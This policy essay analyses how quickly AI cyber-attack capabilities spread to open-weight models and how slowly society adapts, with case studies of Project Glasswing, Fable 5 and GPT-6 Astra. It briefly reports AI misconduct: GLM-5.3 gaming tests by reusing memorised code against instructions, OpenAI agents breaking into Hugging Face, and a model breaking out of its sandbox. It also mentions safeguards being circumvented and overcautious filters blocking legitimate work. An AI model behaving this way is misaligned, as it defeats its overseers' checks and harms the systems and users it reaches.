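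The price of running a model is a smaller obstacle. AISI calculated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Harder work costs more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, which a criminal gang could afford but a teenager might not.

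Reliability is a greater obstacle. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none but completed only three, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In AISI's 32-step network, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. These networks had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

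Tests can also overstate how well a model will find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in publicly available code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it.

A model also needs a harness before it can carry out an attack. AISI and Irregular are experienced at getting models to perform long tasks, which a beginner would find difficult to do from scratch. But harnesses spread in the same way as weights. Once someone publishes a good one, as the developer of ARTEX did, other people can use it without knowing how to build it.

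### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Falling costs make some policies less effective over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whatever systems are currently most advanced. A fixed-capability target covers any system with a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, however old or cheap the system becomes.

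When a dangerous ability first appears, both kinds of policy cover the same few developers. Suppose a government monitors every training run that costs at least $100 million, and at first only those runs can produce the ability. If r is 3, a $1.2 million run can produce it four years later. The government can keep the old threshold and miss most of the new developers, or lower the threshold and monitor far more companies. Even a lower threshold won't catch someone who downloads a finished model.

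Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason nuclear controls are a poor model for controls on AI misuse.

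A policy aimed at the most advanced models doesn't weaken in the same way, as long as building them still takes huge numbers of chips. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which can't stop someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement but can limit how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring the largest clusters would let governments see the most advanced capabilities early, even after older ones had spread.

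Some people reply that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. Pilz and colleagues point to a possible exception: even a very capable protein model may not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner accepts limited restrictions that delay the spread of a dangerous ability to give society time to prepare. But she expects indefinite restrictions to become more intrusive and less effective.

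## Why society may adapt more slowly than AI advances

A delay in the spread of a dangerous ability helps only if people use the time to prepare. To prepare, somebody has to notice what the new models can do, and the people in charge have to agree that it matters. Then experts have to design a response, a government or company has to pay for it, and the organisations at risk have to put it in place.

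Each step adds a delay. Suppose a group of hospitals takes two months to notice that AI models can break into networks like its own, three months to agree that this is urgent, three to design better defences, six to get the money in the next annual budget and twelve to install everything:

2 + 3 + 3 + 6 + 12 = 26 months

If an AI model did all the design work in an afternoon, the hospitals would still need about 23 months. Setting money aside in advance would help them more than faster design, because it could save six months.

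Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a similar process as a repeating cycle of three steps: assess the risks, choose a response, and implement it while measuring whether it works. They think the first step is harder for AI than it was for smoking, because AI's part in a harm is often indirect. A bank that loses its customers' data may never find out whether the thief used an AI model. Understanding the danger isn't enough either, since measures against smoking took decades to bring in even after its harms were common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues say that too little shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination can hold up the last step.

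Society can start some of the work of adapting before anyone gets hurt. By 2024, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

### Patches, old systems and laws

A software patch is usually the quickest response. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says companies could once test a critical security update for a week before installing it, the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports. He says they now sometimes have to install it almost immediately, which risks making their systems unstable.

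Many organisations take far longer than a week to install security fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Almost two months later, the WannaCry ransomware spread through that flaw and disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the fix.

Replacing old systems takes years. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and stopped routinely fixing it in 2014, but some English hospital machines still ran it in 2017. Equipment with built-in software can last even longer, since few shops would replace a working freezer because its software is out of date. 24tv.ua mentions a Swedish supermarket whose freezers warmed to 50°C after a cyberattack.

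Laws also change slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

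| Response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test a patch | A critical update, before AI sped up attacks | About a week |
| Install a patch everywhere | English hospitals before WannaCry | Unfinished after almost 2 months |
| Replace an old system | Windows XP in English hospitals | Unfinished 3 years after routine fixes ended |
| Pass and apply a law | High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | Over 6½ years from the proposal |

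These are single cases, not averages, and three of the four are cases of delay. But the gaps between the rows are so large that averages would probably put them in the same order. The high-risk duties would not have stopped a hacker or a bioterrorist anyway.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for such work an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when that ability becomes widely available. It therefore has two parts:

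adaptation buffer = warning + capability lag

The warning is the time from a clear forecast of an AI ability to the first frontier model that has it. The capability lag is the time from then until an open-weight model has it too. Adaptation succeeds if it takes less time than the warning and the lag combined. If nobody forecasts the ability, society has only the lag in which to adapt.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer before they release open models, and better forecasting can make it start earlier. Toner counts AI companies' uplift trials as forecasting of this kind. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing an OpenAI system card that described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found that models from mid-2025 gave no significant benefit on its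 main measure. A warning can be early or wrong, and people who prepare for a danger that doesn't arrive may be less willing to prepare the next time.

Toner acknowledges that buffers may not be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also notes that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. In that case there would be no lag, and defenders would have only whatever warning they had already received.

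### A worked case from April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a test AISI later gave to GLM-5.2. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In its July tests, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If that lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

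An open model partly did so even sooner. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. In joint tests with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. That was worse than Mythos Preview's result in April and far behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps by the time of these tests. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for about 20.

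GLM-5.3 had followed by September, and Fasano and colleagues judged it strong at building complete exploits. The length of this buffer therefore depends on what a defender is worried about. An organisation that could be ruined by a model succeeding once in ten attempts had less than four months after the announcement, while one worried only about a model that could reliably build exploits had about five.

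Either was long enough to install patches, but not to complete the hospitals' 26-month project. If they had started on 7 April 2026, they would have finished in June 2028. To finish by 7 November 2026, the latest date in the range, they would have needed 19 months' warning:

26 months − 7 months = 19 months

The hospitals would have had to start in September 2024. No model completed any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks until April 2025, so the hospitals would have been asking for money based on a forecast, with little evidence to show a sceptical finance director.

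This test treats adaptation as all or nothing, but adaptation is usually partial. The hospitals could protect their most exposed systems in the first four months and replace the rest over the next two years. Attackers would then find fewer ways in. A buffer also ends gradually, since an open model that succeeds once in ten attempts does less damage than one that succeeds every time.

### How fast capabilities are growing

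The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and works out how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

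METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The update in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same doubling time for the whole period, but a much shorter one for recent years:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
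| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

The last row is the least certain. METR's older set of tasks gives a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so changing the tasks accounts for part of the apparent speed. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 729.

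METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes nearly every long task, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 100. The newest measurements therefore don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026.

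For hacking, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a similar measure with a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model still gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

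AISI has the same trouble with the hardest tasks. It has only six that take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it also means they understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get from the same model.

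Other estimates are broadly similar. AISI applied the 80% standard to METR's software results and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. These estimates share data or methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Still, about four months is a reasonable working figure for the doubling time in recent years, and seven months for the longer period.

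The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update, links it to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from success and failure. Developers used to spend little on this training, so they could increase that spending quickly. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizeable share of their spending on computation.

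AI's progress at hacking showed little sign of slowing by the end of 2026. AISI built a simulated company network with much stronger protection than its earlier ones and no attack route planted in it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take over the network, while the newer OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A run typically took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

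The network was still easier to break into than a well-defended company's. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it told British organisations to review their risk assessments. For many, that means returning to the first step of adaptation while they are still paying for their last response.

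### What acceleration does to the buffer

Faster progress at the frontier could shorten the buffer, depending on how other developers follow. Suppose they always trail by the same amount of capability, measured in doublings. Then:

capability lag = doublings behind × doubling time

If open models are one doubling behind the leading models, they lag by seven months at the old pace of progress and four months at the new one. Defenders then have three fewer months to prepare, even if they work as fast as before. Lyptus Research's figures are consistent with a gap of one doubling, because it estimated both the lag on hacking tasks and the recent doubling time at 5.7 months.

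But followers may trail by a fixed length of time. Collecting a leading model's answers, training on them and preparing a release might take half a year however fast the frontier moves. The gap in capability would then grow as progress sped up. A model seven months behind is one doubling behind if the doubling time is seven months, but almost two behind if it is four months.

Measurements of the lag don't clearly favour either account. Epoch AI once put the average lag on its general index at three months, and later put it at four for January to May 2026, so that lag shows no sign of shrinking. In hacking, the middle of AISI's range for the lag fell by about a third, from 8 months for most of 2025 to 5.5. The formula predicts a fall of just over 40% for a change in doubling time from seven months to four, so it fits the hacking figures fairly well.

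AISI's newer range is based on only two open models, though Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds some support. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models first solved parts of it in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 had reached that level by the summer. Irregular concludes only that the gap between open and closed models "may be shrinking" on some long hacking tasks, and it still found the best closed models clearly more reliable. The lag may have shortened for hacking, but it has not shortened in general.

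Faster progress makes adaptation harder even if the lag stays the same. Suppose every doubling creates one new danger that takes the hospitals 26 months to deal with. At a seven-month doubling time, they have about four such projects under way at once. At four months, they have six or seven, all needing the same staff and money. There is a similar problem in law. The EU postponed its first high-risk duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. If the four-month doubling time continues, that delay allows four doublings, so models could handle tasks 16 times as long on the new date as on the old one.

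### Two records of adjustment

AI-made sexual images are an example of how the steps can add up. OpenAI announced its DALL-E 2 image generator in April 2022 and restricted what people could make with it. Less than five months later, in August, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, which people could run on a home computer without those restrictions.

Bernardi and colleagues cite reports from 2023, the year after Stable Diffusion was released, that people were using open-weight models to make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires member states to criminalise sharing such fakes of adults without consent, but gives them until June 2027 to comply. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse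 material. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the ban applies only from 2 December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

Noticing the problem took about a year, and the ban began to apply about four months after it entered into force. Nearly all the remaining three years went into agreeing on a response and writing it into law. Victims had some protection in the meantime, because some countries acted sooner and many of the worst images were already illegal under older laws. But the ban can't remove the models people have already downloaded. The EU could also learn from harm as it happened, and it would be terrible to have to learn about a biological weapon that way.

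Software security is adapting faster, but its workload is growing. According to 24tv.ua's summary of a CNET article, the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, registered over 17,000 entries in October 2026, up from fewer than 5,000 a year earlier. November's total had already passed 10,000 when CNET counted.

AI helps researchers find flaws that were there all along, so a rise like this doesn't mean that software became three times worse. When a defender finds a flaw first, users are safer once they have installed the fix. But some of the new flaws come from code that AI wrote and nobody checked properly. Somebody has to write, test and install a patch for each serious flaw, old or new. A team that could review 5,000 entries a month would have ended October with 12,000 left over. No single organisation uses all the software in the catalogue, but companies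 that make widely used products can't ignore the flaws in their own.

The experts CNET interviewed expect the adjustment to take about two years. Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the device security company Finite State, thinks software could become several times safer within one or two years because people are finding and fixing so many flaws. His company sells this kind of work, so he has a reason to be hopeful. Even if he is right, one or two years is longer than the lag AISI measured, and attackers could exploit the remaining flaws in the meantime.

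### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think that talk of AI capabilities doubling every few months misleads people about how fast the world will change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

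They separate four stages that people often treat as one. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan lists these as inventing a method, such as language models; turning it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in; early adoption by individuals; and adaptation by everyone else. He sees a big gap between models and products, and says that tests of models don't measure whether products are useful. A hospital can't use a model that does well on METR's tasks until someone builds it into a medical product, regulators approve it and staff change how they work. METR concedes part of this point, acknowledging that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

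If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has more time than the doubling rates suggest to deal with AI's effects on jobs, schools and courts. Those effects arrive only as organisations adopt AI, so slow adoption gives lawmakers longer to respond. But attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, without needing a regulator's approval or a new budget.

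Slow adoption can even put defenders at a disadvantage. If hospitals take years to adopt AI for diagnosing patients, they may also take years to adopt AI for finding security holes in their networks. The obstacles that protect people from sudden economic change would then also expose them to attackers who can adopt AI more easily.

Attackers also face a gap between having a capable model and turning it into something useful. The attackers in the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point studied, for instance, found many weaknesses but earned nothing. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would face a wider gap, because they would also need a laboratory, materials and practice. The argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore most reassuring about jobs, less so about biological attacks, and least so about hacking.

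## Restricting who can use the most capable models

A developer can give defenders more time by deciding who may use a new model and when. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters, and followed it with two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

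OpenAI reported that it had by then seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any extremists doing so. Waiting longer would have achieved little in any case, because in August two recent Brown University graduates had published a model of the same size that they built from OpenAI's public description.

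GPT-2 was not necessarily a false alarm, because spam doesn't identify what wrote it and OpenAI could have missed some misuse. Releasing the model in stages let the company watch how people used a weaker version before it published a stronger one. However, it published the weights each time, so it could not have reversed any of the releases.

### From refusals to no release

Developers now use several kinds of restriction, listed here from loosest to tightest:

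| Restriction | Malicious novice | Skilled attacker | Legitimate beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Loses much of the direct help | Loses some help but can do more unaided | Gets refusals to some honest questions |
| Identity checks | Is easier to trace but may pass | May use someone else's account | Gets in but gives up anonymity |
| Vetted access for defenders | Has no access | Has to deceive the company or take over a member's account | Usually has no access |
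| Release in stages | Has to wait | Has to wait or use a rival's model | Has to wait |
| No release | Has no access | Has to steal the weights | Has no access |

Determined people can circumvent any safeguard now in use, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes. Filters still hinder novices the most, because novices can't do the blocked step themselves.

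Beginners and attackers often ask the same questions, which makes filtering difficult. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.2 with stricter filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. A biology student with an innocent question therefore still gets some help. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version and says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

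Identity checks work mainly by making people easier to trace. They may deter a thief who fears arrest, but they can't detect intent, so a novice who intends harm would pass with a valid passport and no criminal record.

Vetting excludes that novice, but it is hardest on honest beginners. A self-taught student has no employer to vouch for them and no record of security work, so their application looks much like one from the person the company wants to keep out. Anthropic's verification programme, which has had three levels of access since October 2026, is for qualifying security professionals.

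A company can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Since August 2026, Anthropic has offered Enterprise customers a scan of their code by Mythos 5, which returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers never give the model instructions directly, so they have less chance to steer it towards an attack. But a list of flaws also helps an attacker if other organisations run the same code, so the company still has to make sure that customers scan only code they own.

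A model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company can use it. Someone could steal its weights, or it could cause damage during development, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and had no plans for a general release. In the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic based its decision on these findings.

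One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. Mythos Preview found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and wrote working exploits for many of them.

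AISI also found a large advance in its tests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic did release generally.

Eleven partners joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing at its launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*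 (2026).

The partners soon found more flaws than they could easily handle. Anthropic's May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

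Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, few of the flaws it found there had been through the whole process:

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
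| Patched | 75 |

The rows don't form a perfect sequence, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked first. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic thought it had missed some patches and expected more to follow, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

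Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, but outside security firms did most of the checking, and the low number of patches isn't a favourable result for the project. The May update also includes a result that supports wider access. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. The 2,100 can't be fairly compared with the 75, because they include less serious flaws and companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can deal with outside reports.

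### When comparable models became public

Defenders didn't have these abilities to themselves for long. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that anyone could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed it in three, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the expert-level tasks, at 71.4%. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

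The two models were less evenly matched at building exploits, where Mythos Preview did much better in CAISI's tests. Glasswing's partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than 23 days. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards. A novice could get an account in April but could not download a comparable model until the summer at the earliest.

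On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later, the company launched Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with filters. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, or competition may have made Anthropic more willing to rely on them.

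### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released most of GPT-6 Astra's abilities but held back the most dangerous ones. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

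Astra scored 100% on a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself.

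OpenAI planned to release Astra soon to ordinary users with these functions blocked. A small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity.

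These numbers come from OpenAI's own tests, and an attacker may think of something the testers did not. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in giving defenders access. According to Fortune (2026), the company regards selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

### The nonproliferation proposal

So far, companies have restricted their models voluntarily, and another company can undo the effect by releasing a similar model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper's proposal has three parts.

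Governments would first track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. New software could make chips report their location, require regular permission to keep working, or block connections to unapproved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these controls would limit what a hostile group could do because computing power largely determines capability. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train models and their scores on standard tests.

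Companies would also protect their model weights better, with the government helping to vet staff and sharing intelligence about hackers. These measures are meant to stop terrorists, and employees who might leak a model on principle, but not the most capable states. Protection against those states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons.

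Finally, AI companies would use safeguards to detect and refuse dangerous requests, as companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens.

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But the computation needed for a particular ability falls every year, so the correlation with computing power doesn't show that chip controls would keep that ability from spreading. The location check would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show that a chip has left the country but not who is using it.

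The proposal also depends on other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its chips if the United States did, because neither country wants terrorists to have such tools. They point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-interest. But Chinese companies have since published the weights of models that can build exploits, so this shared interest has not yet led to restraint on hacking.

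### Toner's objection

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the proposal. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that long-term nonproliferation is the only answer. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later. After that, enforcement would grow more intrusive and less effective.

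She is equally critical of supporters of open models who think this settles the matter. If restrictions won't work for long, the danger remains and somebody has to deal with it another way. She therefore supports short delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before equivalents become openly available. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want something similar, such as delaying open releases by a year or two.

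Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that an intrusive system is worth having if a single biological attack could kill millions. But Toner also objects that if the system stops working, people will have given up their privacy and still face the attack. Most of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If defences against a particular danger would take three years to build and the ability to cause it would reach home computers in two, a restriction that delays this by a year is very valuable. But it only postpones the danger if nobody is building the defences.

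### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access point out that restrictions also keep out people who would do good with a model. After the expansion in June, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need such tools. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With so few places, it made sense for the company to choose partners whose failure could hurt the most people, but a small town's water company was unlikely to be among them. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its systems were attacked and the safeguards on hosted models blocked its requests for help.

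Restrictions also hurt people learning computer security, who train by breaking into practice systems. A student who can't use the best tools will be less prepared to defend against them. Independent researchers can test a closed model only on the company's terms. If they have the model's weights, they can study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later without asking permission.

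Access also affects competition. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products and were among Glasswing's first partners, so a start-up outside the programme had to compete with them without the model. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Both AI companies judge who is trustworthy and also sell to those they approve. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restriction, worry about this kind of concentration.

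Governments can also restrict who can use a model. On 12 June 2026, days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a fair and transparent legal process.

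The government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models, and that the government could reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

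The main reply to the case for wide access is that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared, the order would have stopped its use within hours, but no government could have done that to GLM-5.3. Anyone who has been too cautious with a hosted model can lift the restriction later, as the US government did with Fable 5 after less than three weeks.

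That is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous ability, but a much weaker one against letting more people use a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw. Small defenders and students could get most of what they need from hosted models with more precise filters and cheaper access. Independent researchers would lose more, because some of their work needs the weights.

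### What a delay buys

Anthropic found that a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. A volunteer who had 20 such flaws to fix, and worked on one at a time, could finish one in the 23 days before GPT-5.5 was public. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement. By then the volunteer could finish seven, leaving 13 unpatched, and every user would also have to install the patches.

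Paying for a second volunteer would double the number of fixes without further delay. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of free model use for open-source security. This may help in the same way, but the credits don't supply people to review patches or persuade hospitals to install them.

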